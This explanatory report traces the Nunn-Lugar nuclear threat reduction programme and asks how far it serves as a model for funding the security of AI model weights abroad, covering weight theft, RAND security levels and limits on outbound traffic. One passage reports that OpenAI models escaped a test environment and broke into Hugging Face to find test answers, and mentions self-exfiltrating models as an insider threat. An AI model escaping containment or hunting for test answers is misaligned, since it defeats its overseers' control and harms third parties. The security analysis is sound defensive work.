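Sam Nunn drafted his first proposal with Les Aspin, chair of the House Armed Services Committee. The proposal would have let President George H. W. Bush spend $1 billion of Pentagon money on humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union and on dismantling its weapons. They added it to a $291 billion defence bill during final negotiations between the House and Senate, but had to remove it on 13 November 1991.

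The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* reported that conservative Republicans began the revolt against the plan, but many Democrats also disliked it. Democratic leaders had been accusing Bush of neglecting problems at home during hard economic times, and Democrat Harris Wofford had just won a Senate seat in an upset by campaigning on them. Bush said only that he had "no objection" to the plan. Nunn complained that colleagues in both parties agreed with him, but their voters wanted Washington to "take care of our own needs".

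On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller plan. By then a Harvard study had warned of "loose nukes" that might spread within or beyond Soviet borders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* says the study, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations helped fund, played a significant part in persuading Nunn, Lugar and other senators. Open Philanthropy is itself a grant-maker, so it has some interest in showing what foundations can achieve. The heads of the Soviet weapons complex also came to Washington to lobby. Ted Stevens, a Republican senator, said they had made "a very compelling case", according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists.

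The new plan offered up to $500 million, about 0.17% of the defence budget, to help destroy weapons, and let the president decide whether to spend it. Supporters presented it as defence. Joe Biden, then a senator, said the United States would be "assisting ourselves".

That argument probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that a few hours later senators voted 87 to 7 to spend another $200 million flying food and medicine to Soviet cities, which was plainly aid. The White House had also come to support the new plan, and the parties had agreed to stop using the issue against each other. These changes may have mattered more. The House passed the weapons measure by voice vote, Lugar recalled in an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the final law allowed $400 million for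 it.

### Would Russia spend the savings on new missiles?

Senator Malcolm Wallop raised this objection in the 1991 debate, and critics repeated it for more than a decade. Representative Gerald Solomon put it simply in 1996, saying "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money." The critics' best evidence was that while Americans paid to scrap Russia's old missiles, Russia was producing a new intercontinental missile, the SS-27, and reportedly digging a huge underground military complex at Yamantau in the Urals. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, argued that the aid had eased the Russian army's money troubles and so helped to pay for the war in Chechnya.

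The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, a 2003 briefing for legislators, gives the supporters' replies. They pointed out that Russia received equipment and services instead of cash. They also said that without help Russia would build the new missiles anyway and leave the old ones standing. American negotiators had wanted Russia to replace its large multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead missiles like the SS-27, which they thought were less suited to a surprise attack.

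Aid in kind can also free money, which weakens the first reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States does $400 million of dismantling work in a year, $100 million of which Russia would otherwise have done itself. The aid buys $300 million of extra dismantling and frees $100 million for Russia to spend on other things, perhaps missiles.

Whether the aid freed money for Russia depends on what Russia would have done alone, which weakens the arguments on both sides. Critics who said that Russia would have scrapped the missiles anyway had a good case that the aid freed money. But the Cato Institute also complained that the programme had done very little, in which case it can't have freed much. The Pentagon spent only about $120 million in the programme's first three years. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably meet its treaty limits alone, but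 argued that American help made the cuts faster and safer. If so, the aid did save Russia some money it would have spent later.

### Waste, Russian wealth and American needs

Because the programme started slowly, some members of Congress suspected that the money was being spent on flights and hotels for delegations to Moscow. In 1994 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not yet checked whether recipients were using the aid as intended. A later GAO review of an Energy Department scheme to find civilian work for weapons scientists found that Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money, and that taxes and fees had reduced the scientists' share.

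The critics' clearest example of waste was the unused rocket-fuel plant. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the Pentagon should have known Russia would use the fuel. He added a clause to the 2004 defence bill requiring American managers on project sites. Requiring managers was a better response to the waste than cutting the budget, because the plant had failed for lack of checking.

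Critics used Russia's finances as an argument against the funding in bad years and in good ones. In the 1990s they feared that Russia would not pay its share and that the United States would have to pay more than it had promised. Two projects supported these fears. Washington had said it would limit its contribution to a storage building for weapons plutonium at Mayak, in the Urals, to $275 million, but by May 2003 it had signed contracts for $336 million. The two countries also planned to split the $160 million cost of converting Russia's last plutonium-producing reactors. The cost more than doubled, and after the rouble collapsed in 1998 Russia said it could not pay its half.

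When higher oil prices later filled the Russian treasury, opponents asked why Americans were paying at all. Supporters could answer that the United States gained from secure warhead storage no matter who paid for it, and that Russia might still spend its new money elsewhere. Those are good reasons to pay for some of the work but not all of it, and Congress increasingly asked Russia to share the cost.

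The complaint about American military needs was strongest at first, when the money came out of the Pentagon's existing budget. Congress provided separate funds from the 1994 fiscal year. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon spent about $8 billion a year on keeping its long-range nuclear forces running, about twenty times the cost of the $400 million programme. William Perry, the defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means".

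Perry had less success defending spending on new homes for retired Soviet officers. He explained that several of the new states had laws against disbanding a unit until its officers had housing, which held up the removal of missiles. Opponents replied that American veterans needed houses too, and Congress banned the spending starting in fiscal year 1996. It also banned funding for environmental clean-up at former bases, which Ukraine and Belarus had requested.

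Congress became more willing to pay when the danger seemed closer. In early 2001 George W. Bush's new administration asked for $138.8 million to secure Russian nuclear material, although the Energy Department had planned to request more than $200 million. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress provided about $179 million and then another $120 million in an emergency bill.

### The six conditions

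Under the 1991 law, no country could receive aid until the president certified, every year, that it was "committed to" six things:

- spending substantial resources of its own on destroying its weapons;
- avoiding any military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed;
- keeping fissile material from scrapped warheads out of new ones;
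- helping the United States to verify the destruction it paid for;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

The words "committed to" allowed presidents to certify a country on the basis of its promises. The Clinton administration had doubts about Russia's compliance with agreements on chemical and biological weapons, but certified it every year because President Yeltsin had promised to resolve them. It also accepted that Russia was not reusing uranium from old warheads, because Russia was selling 500 tonnes of it. Critics pointed out that nobody outside Russia knew what was happening to the rest.

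Clinton withdrew Belarus's certification for the 1998 fiscal year over human rights, at about the time that American sanctions ended the upgrades at Sosny. Representative Ronald Dellums had argued against such penalties in the 1990s debates, when House members wanted to tie the aid to Russia's war in Chechnya and its dealings with Iran and Cuba. He said that using the programme this way "cuts off our nose to spite our face". Supporters of the aid added that $400 million a year was too little to change Russian foreign policy.

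In April 2002 the Bush administration announced that it could not certify Russia's commitment to the chemical and biological weapons treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush officials had the same information as the Clinton administration. Without certification, the Pentagon could not sign new contracts in Russia, although the Energy Department's work continued because the requirement did not apply to it. Bush wanted the projects to continue, so he asked Congress for the power to waive the requirement.

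Funding resumed that summer, but Digges (2002) of the Norwegian environmental group Bellona reported in August that it would stop again on 1 October unless Congress acted. The Senate wanted a permanent waiver and the House wanted a one-year waiver. They compromised on three years in a law of 2 December 2002.

That waiver expired at the end of September 2005. According to the Arms Control Association, negotiators from the two chambers dropped a Senate proposal to abolish the conditions, and Congress then allowed the president to waive them one year at a time. A 2007 Senate bill again proposed abolishing them, on the grounds that a president needed to be able to use the programme in a way that matched the importance Congress gave it. A law of 3 August 2007 deleted the prohibition on aid, according to the 2007 US Code.

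The Bush administration defended combining a strict test with a waiver as a way to press Russia towards openness without stopping the work. In 2002 the test did stop the work, until Congress let Bush waive it. Conditions that a president can waive are probably still worth having, since some members might have voted against the money without them. But the waiver needs to exist before a country first fails the test, or contractors will have to wait while legislators negotiate.

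### The plant at Shchuch'ye

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stock, stored at seven sites. In 1992 the United States agreed to help destroy them. It later promised to design, build and equip a plant at Shchuch'ye, in the south of western Siberia, to destroy about 14% of the stock. The Pentagon estimated that this would cost the United States $750 million.

Opponents in the House thought the plant would bring the United States little benefit. In 1998 their committee described Russia's chemical weapons as more of an environmental problem than a threat to American security, and wanted to spend the money on destroying missiles. A GAO study the next year strengthened their case by finding that the project had fallen 18 months behind schedule since October 1997, partly because Russia had been slow to describe the weapons. It also pointed out that Russia needed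 four more plants to destroy all its nerve agent, and that nobody had said who would pay for them. The House then won two years of votes against the plant.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Decision by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 and 1999 | Money for the plant | House voted for cuts, and the final laws restored the money |
| 2000 and 2001 | Money to begin building | Congress banned construction spending |
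| 2002 | $50 million for chemical weapons destruction | Approved, with six new conditions |
| 2003 | $133.6 million | $50 million |
| 2004 | $200.3 million | Approved in full |

The House wanted the United States to pay for better security at the chemical weapons depots instead of a plant to destroy the weapons. Guards and fences would have reduced the risk of theft sooner, because the plant could not open before 2005. However, they would have needed money for as long as the weapons existed, and Russia had a treaty duty to destroy the weapons anyway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Funding and Foot-Dragging Delay Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* reported that Russia should have destroyed 1% of its stock by 29 April 2000 but had destroyed almost nothing. The American funding freeze did not cause this, because the plant would not have been open by then.

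Congress relented in December 2001. Brugger reports in *U.S. Reinstates Funds for Russian Chemical Demilitarization* (Arms Control Association) that other countries had promised or given more money, Russia had raised its own spending, and Bush supported the project. Lugar had also been lobbying House members. The new conditions required Russia to give a full account of its chemical weapons stock, destroy all its nerve agent at a single site, and set aside at least $25 million a year for destruction. Russia estimated in a later plan that destroying the whole stock would cost about $5.6 billion. At $25 million a year, spending that much would take more than two centuries.

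The requirement for a full account was the hardest to meet, because American officials doubted Russia's figures. Congress allowed a one-year waiver, and construction began in March 2003, two years late. Bush waived the conditions again that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Funds OK'd for Shchuch'ye Destruction Facility*.

By 2006 the estimated American cost had risen to more than $1 billion, and the opening had slipped from 2006 to 2009. The freeze accounts for about two of those three years. When GAO auditors returned to the site, they found other causes. A major Russian subcontractor had gone bankrupt, bids for finishing the main building were incomplete or far too high, and a new Russian regulator had added requirements. From October 2005 the wait for one subcontract cost the Pentagon more than $3 million a month. GAO also found that the contractor had left almost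 $29 million of spending out of its progress reports.

Russia paid for a second destruction building, almost identical to the American one, and for the site's gas, water and electricity. Canada paid for the railway. Since 2002 the United States and other donors had committed almost $2 billion to destroying Russian chemical weapons. The House had therefore been right that others could contribute more, and its refusal may have encouraged them to.

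American and Russian priorities still differed. Russia wanted to destroy its largest munitions first, because they held the most chemical and destroying them would help it meet the treaty's deadlines. The depot at Shchuch'ye held smaller ones, which a thief could carry more easily. A donor worried about terrorism therefore had a good reason to pay for the plant there. The House overlooked this when it described the problem as environmental.

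American participation ended when the umbrella agreement lapsed in 2013, and Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, five years after the extended treaty deadline. If the plant handled everything it was built for, it destroyed about 5,600 tonnes. The House's fear that the other plants would never be funded was wrong.

### Objections in Russia

Russia kept Americans out of its weapons plants partly because it feared spies. Some Russian officials also wanted to see American plants first, and Russia had no routine procedure for admitting foreigners, so each visit needed a separate decision. A panel led by former senator Howard Baker and lawyer Lloyd Cutler reported in 2001 that only an order from the top of the government would change this.

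Russian secrecy made the aid harder to defend in Washington. The United States wanted proof that the plutonium in the Mayak store would come from dismantled warheads, but after more than five years of negotiation Russia had not agreed on how to show this. Congress therefore refused to pay for a second wing of the store without such an agreement. Russia also insisted on dismantling its warheads alone. Critics complained that the programme had not led to the verified destruction of a single warhead, although the Clinton administration said that this had never been the programme's purpose.

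In 2012 the United States proposed renewing the umbrella agreement with most of its original terms. That October, Russian officials said they were ready to let it lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service, they preferred losing the money to letting American contractors into military sites. Pride, which Bunn saw behind the wider break of 2014, probably contributed to this decision too, and Russia had become rich enough to act on it.

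### Other countries, and Russia after 2014

The House's opposition in 2002 to Lugar's plan for Pentagon work outside the former Soviet Union was partly about which department should run it. After rejecting the plan twice, House members voted to move up to $78 million to a State Department fund for the same kind of work. Under the compromise that allowed short projects, the president also had to consider whether another department would do them better.

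Sceptics also doubted that the Russian model would work elsewhere. A government that had not just lost an empire might refuse to admit Americans, or might want a stronger arsenal instead of a smaller one. Better security could make weapons easier to deploy and use. This worry was greatest for countries such as Pakistan, which was building up its nuclear forces. It did not apply to a state like Albania, which wanted to get rid of its chemical weapons. Some lawyers also questioned whether the United States could legally help nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan.

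After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, House members tried to bring back conditions like those of 1991. Their defence bill for 2015 would have stopped spending on threat reduction in Russia until the Pentagon or the Energy Department certified that Russian forces had left Ukraine and that Russia was obeying two arms control treaties. The final defence act dropped these conditions but called for the security work to end by 2018. Congress also kept a separate ban on most new Energy Department work in Russia, and no energy secretary had waived it by 2020.

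Under the old conditions, Bush asked for a waiver within months of refusing to certify Russia, because contractors were waiting to continue their work. There was less reason to waive the ban, because by the 2016 fiscal year Russia had already sent most of the Americans home and little work remained.

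## How far does the comparison between nuclear material and AI model weights hold?

The comparison holds best as a reason to pay for security abroad. In both cases, a theft from one badly guarded site can harm people in other countries, so whoever runs the site has too little reason of their own to prevent it. The comparison is weaker on what the money can achieve. A state can count its uranium, sometimes recover what is stolen, and ship the rest abroad. These measures work less well for model weights, which are computer files. A model's lead over its competitors, which makes it worth stealing, may also last only a few months.

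### What a theft leaves behind

A plant that measures its uranium properly will eventually notice a theft because some of the stock is missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original on the server, so checking the original will not reveal the theft. The owner has to detect the copying itself, from records of who opened the file and how much data left the building. Much of the American equipment in Russia was for measuring, sealing and counting material, and most of it has no use for protecting weights. A donor would instead have to pay for access records and staff to read them.

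This also makes it less reassuring that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted, no thefts have been publicly confirmed. A company could check every file it owns and still not know that a copy exists elsewhere.

Stolen weights are also harder to recover than stolen uranium. The police who seized stolen uranium in Prague took it off the market, but police who seize a stolen hard drive can't tell whether the thief copied its contents first. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Nuclear donors could pay for border detectors in case the guards failed. There is hardly any similar backup for weights, so the case for protecting them where they are stored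 is stronger than it was for uranium.

Stolen weights can also be put to use sooner than stolen nuclear material. A thief with highly enriched uranium still has to build a weapon, which takes skilled people and gives the police time to find them. A thief with weights needs computers and the model's architecture, the design that specifies how the numbers fit together. RAND thinks the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. It put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At four tokens for every three words, that is less than $7 per million words. The largest models need specialised chips, but a thief may be able to rent them.

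The harm from a stolen model is less certain than the harm from a nuclear bomb, because it depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves. A government would therefore find it harder to justify to its parliament any spending on protecting model weights abroad.

Uranium also can't leave a building by itself, but an AI model might be able to. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) describes how several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a test, not for weights. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, treats a model that copies itself out of the building as a new kind of insider threat. According to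 the draft, most defences against foreign spies should also work against such a model, so a donor would probably not need a separate programme.

### How long copying takes

A thief can carry enough uranium for a bomb in a bag. For someone stealing model weights over a network, the closest thing to an obstacle is the size of the file. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

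- At 100 megabits a second, copying it takes 8,000,000 ÷ 100 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

Copying the weights takes *N* × *b* ÷ *r* seconds, where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bits that store each one, and *r* is the speed of the line in bits per second. At the higher speed, the copying could finish before anyone read the access records, while at the lower speed the owner has three months to notice it.

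This is the reasoning behind limits on outbound traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if attackers defeat the other defences. Each laboratory would set its limit according to the size of the model. Anything larger would have to leave on encrypted drives under guard.

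The limit protects only large models. One with 10 billion parameters would take 22 hours to copy at 1 megabit a second. Thieves may also be able to compress a large one. Preliminary work cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that about one bit per parameter is feasible, which would cut the 93 days to about 12. An owner should therefore base the limit on the compressed size. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the site still needs guards and searches at the door.

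The answers to legitimate users travel over the same line. At six characters a word, a line of 1 megabit a second carries about 20,000 words of plain text each second, enough for a thousand people each receiving 20 words a second. That might suit a government ministry, but not a service with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, and others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

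*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that an owner can tighten the limit on outbound data and still deliver the model's answers, because text compresses much better than weights do. The strongest model could also send only a few bits to a weaker model that isn't subject to the limit, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

For a donor, a limit on how fast data can leave a site has some of the advantages of a fence, because it works when nobody is watching. But the site's operator can remove the limit, and would have a commercial reason to do so as the number of customers grew.

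### RAND's five levels

RAND based its advice on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, security firms and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The table lists the attackers each level should stop and some of the measures it requires. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it requires |
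|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limited access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, records of all sensitive access, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
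| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, chips that protect weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. SL2 does not cover theft by employees, although RAND considered it one of the biggest risks to an SL2 site. The first stage of the American security upgrades in Russia left a similar gap in protection against theft by employees.

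The levels describe what a set of measures should achieve, and RAND did not intend them as a standard for inspectors to enforce. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would keep everyone out, and others that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A donor would therefore have a fairly good idea of what it was buying if it paid for SL2, but would be relying on contested opinion if it paid for SL4.

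### How well protected are weights today?

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the task force that later wrote the draft SL5 standard, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It also described limits that Anthropic had placed on outbound traffic, which were enforced through its network rather than through the hardware that SL4 requires. Both estimates are informal judgements, and Thiergart noted that companies do not state their levels publicly.

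Progress beyond SL3 is likely to be slow. War on the Rocks (2025) pointed out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while leading models improve in months. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. They are planning for an attack equivalent to 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their first draft concentrates on what companies must order years ahead, such as shielded buildings and more secure chips. They also ask whether a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help.

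AI companies have made different promises about protecting model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists weight security as an element of twelve companies' policies. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that would adopt RAND's security measures only "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient at certain dangerous tasks. If some of those measures take years to put in place, a company that waits for such evidence would have them too late.

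The publicly known breaches since 2023 mostly involved things other than weights:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology.
- In 2024, according to Thiergart, an engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google.
- In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, through a contractor's access. It happened on the day that the company launched a limited release.

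*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and does not mention any copying of weights in either. People who reach a model on its owner's servers can use it only until the owner shuts them out, so the Anthropic breach did less lasting damage than a stolen copy would have. The intruders came in through a contractor, however, which is evidence that contractors can be a weak point in security.

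### A lead of a few months

Uranium that the Soviet Union enriched in the 1960s would still work in a bomb today, so someone must guard it for as long as it exists. A model loses its value to thieves once they can get an equally good one for free. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public.

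Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that since January the best of these open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months is much less than the "years" of advantage that *AI Security Priorities* said a theft could erase.

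Because the lead is short, a speed limit can protect weights through delay alone. A thief who started copying on the day of a model's release and needed 93 days would have about a month of advantage left. If compression cut the copying to 12 days, the thief would have more than three months. A four-month delay would remove most of the reason for stealing the weights, whereas delaying a uranium thief for three months achieves little unless the police arrive in that time.

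The gap is probably wider for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, warns that such indices test every model in a simple standard set-up, without the tools its developer trained it to use. The indices also mostly cover publicly available models, so a company's best unreleased model may be further ahead.

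The institute (AISI) considers the gap useful because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities are available without safeguards. Securing model weights protects that time. A few months' delay is less valuable than preventing a bomb from being built, but it may be enough to repair many software flaws.

A short lead therefore reduces both the loss from any one theft and the amount a donor should pay to prevent it. But the donor cannot stop paying, because a site that receives each new model always holds something worth stealing.

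### Are weights too different for assistance to help?

Sceptics could point out that American laboratory experts were able to help Russia because they had guarded plutonium at home for decades. If the leading AI companies have reached only about SL3, no donor can yet supply proven protection against the most capable states. Assistance with protecting weights would also never end, whereas the Americans removed the uranium from Ulba in one operation.

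Thieves and rivals can also get much of what they want without stealing weights. They can download an open model and wait a few months for a better one, or train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. In July 2026 the US treasury secretary said the government was looking into whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, though experts disagree about how much those companies depend on distillation, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*. A third way is to learn the techniques behind a model, which RAND considers far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

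These objections show that weight security can't keep a capability secret for long, but it can still be useful because each of the other routes either takes time or produces an imperfect copy. The objection about the donors' own security is strongest for SL4 and SL5. A site that has not reached SL2 needs encryption, access records and locked doors, which donors know how to provide.

The main argument for assistance is that one poorly protected copy of a secret puts everyone who depends on that secret at risk. RAND noted that thieves can steal the weights from a less secure copy, however well the other copies are protected. Copies are likely to be widespread. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that developers train models on purpose-built machines but serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places.

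Suppose, with invented figures, that ten sites hold the same model. Nine each have a 1% chance of theft per year, and the tenth has a 20% chance.

- The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.8 = 27%.
- Halving the risk at all nine strong sites lowers this only to about 23.5%.
- Bringing the tenth site up to the standard of the others lowers it to 9.6%.

A company or government that wanted to protect the model should therefore spend its next dollar at the tenth site, even if that site is abroad. This reasoning applies more strongly to weights than it did to uranium, because a thief who robs the tenth site gets everything the other nine are guarding, whereas robbing one Russian institute yielded only the material held there.

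The argument for paying for security abroad depends on the poorly secured site holding something valuable. Most of the twelve companies on METR's list are American, and none is from a poor country. The non-American ones include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. A less-resourced state might have a national model, but if it is no better than freely available models, nobody needs to guard it for the world's sake. The more likely danger is a copy of a foreign company's best model in a local data centre. The company could decline to put a copy there, a choice the United States never had with Russian uranium.

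### Deleting copies and giving access instead

The equivalent of removing nuclear material is deleting local copies of the weights and letting people use the model over a network from a better-protected site. This resembles replacing a research reactor's highly enriched fuel, because the state keeps the service and gives up the dangerous item. RAND observed that most people who work with a model do not need to read its full weights. The model's owner can also watch for misuse and ban accounts, which is much harder once someone runs a copy on their own hardware, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

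Remote access would usually cost less than making a weak data centre secure, but moving the weights abroad does not protect them if a copy stays behind. At Ulba, the Americans could count the steel drums of uranium onto the aircraft. A government that says it has deleted a file cannot prove that it has no other copy. Deletion therefore requires more trust than the uranium shipments did, unless the owner has kept a record of every copy from the beginning.

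The host also gives up control, because the model's owner could cut off access in a political dispute, raise the price or read the host's data. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged some of its analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. South Africa kept its uranium partly to protect its future choices, and a government might keep its own copy of a model for the same reason. A donor could offer guaranteed access, much as the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel reassures countries that do not enrich uranium. Remote users could still train their own models on the answers, so remote access would protect the weights better than the capability.

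A third option is to leave a copy in the country in a form the host cannot read. Chips that support confidential computing decrypt data only inside a protected area, so even the machine's operator can't see it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered this an important next step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the chips on sale, whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. The lack of physical protection matters most in a poorly guarded data centre, where an intruder or a dishonest employee may be able to reach the chips.

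## Should security aid go to private AI developers or to their governments?

In most cases a donor should sign its agreement with the government, do the work at the company and have the company pay part of the cost. Only a government can give foreign staff legal protection or accept responsibility for accidents on its territory, but it usually doesn't own the weights. A developer that can afford its own security should not receive aid if a law can make it pay.

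Nuclear donors rarely faced this choice. They dealt with ministries and state institutes because states owned the material. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that private firms have driven the most advanced AI, whereas the American military did much to develop nuclear weapons and the internet. A donor that deals only with a ministry could therefore repeat the Pentagon's mistake with Russian rocket fuel, which its official partner, the space agency, did not own.

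Two American nuclear programmes did send money below the level of government, one to individual scientists and the other to hospitals and universities.

### Paying scientists directly

After 1991 many Soviet weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay, and Western governments feared they would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States and other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center in Russia, and a similar centre in Ukraine, to pay these scientists for peaceful research. In 1994 the US Energy Department started its own scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which topped up scientists' salaries for civilian projects that officials hoped would lead to permanent private jobs.

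An American national laboratory, an institute abroad and an American company proposed each project together. The company matched the department's money with cash, equipment or staff time. Because no agreement between governments covered the scheme, ordinary payments would have been taxable, so the department used the two science centres and an American foundation, all tax-exempt, to pay scientists through their personal bank accounts.

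In December 2007 GAO reported on who had received the money. It had complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54%) had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The participants included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. The department's guidance required 60% of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

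The money was somewhat better targeted than the headcount suggests, because people who claimed weapons experience received about $5,000 each on average and the others about $2,900. Some of the others may also have had weapons experience without saying so, because the Russian and Ukrainian governments disliked the question. The 97 projects were not a random sample of the scheme's 929, so the overall share could be higher or lower than 54%.

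The department paid the scientists without going through the Russian government, but it still needed the government to confirm that they had worked on weapons. Each scientist declared a weapons background, which the institute's director and then a ministry certified. Russia refused to supply résumés, and some American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask. The eight to ten stages of review for each project contributed to scientists waiting three months to a year for their pay, but did not establish who had worked on weapons.

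The scientists' employers also benefited. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that the auditors contacted said the money had helped them recruit and keep younger staff. Bellona (2008) reported that Congressman John Dingell asked whether the scheme had "perversely funded a younger generation of (Russian) weapons scientists". Senior officials at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had told the auditors that projects should include scientists of any age, because older scientists can pass weapons expertise to younger ones. That is a fair reason to pay young scientists to leave a weapons institute, but not to help the institute hire them. Arnaudo reported in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some of the institutes also supplied expertise for the reactor Russia was building in Iran, so lawmakers asked whether the scheme was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme.

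The same thing would happen at an AI company. If a donor paid the salaries of its security team, the company could spend what it saved on training its next model.

The State Department, which helped to fund the science centres, decided whether an institute still needed support using criteria such as whether it paid its staff regularly and could attract other funding. The Energy Department had no such test, and was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought could manage alone. Aid to AI developers would need a similar test from the start, because one round of investment can completely change a company's finances.

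### Sharing costs with hospitals

Hospitals and universities use machines containing caesium-137, a highly radioactive material, to treat blood before transfusions and for research. A thief could use the caesium in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with explosives. In 2014 the Energy Department began a voluntary program to help owners replace these machines with X-ray equipment, which contains no radioactive material, as the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* explains.

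- The government removes the old machine free of charge, which the department's Office of Radiological Security values at $500,000 a machine.
- It also pays up to half the price of the X-ray machine. According to Sandia National Laboratories, which manages the contracts, it pays only when the new machine is working and the old one has gone.
- The owner pays the rest, including training, maintenance and spare parts, according to NTI's *Replacing Cesium-137 Research Irradiators*.

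The University of Connecticut's hospital got rid of three irradiators this way. UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer* reports that removing them would have cost the hospital about $1.74 million, and that the government also paid half the price of two new X-ray machines, another $450,000 to $500,000. The government's help was therefore worth about $2.2 million, and the hospital paid the other half of the price of the X-ray machines.

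The programme had replaced 150 machines by April 2020, more than 35% of the national total. By July 2025 the government had removed, or had contracts to remove, 75%. *Cesium-137 irradiators exit Oklahoma* (Nuclear News, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the last machine in Oklahoma had been removed. Congress wants all caesium machines used for blood gone by the end of 2027.

Paying after the work is done protects the donor, as the Pentagon learned when it began reimbursing Russia for destroying rocket motors only after the motors had been burned. Paying afterwards also gives the owner a reason to maintain the new machine, because the owner paid for half of it.

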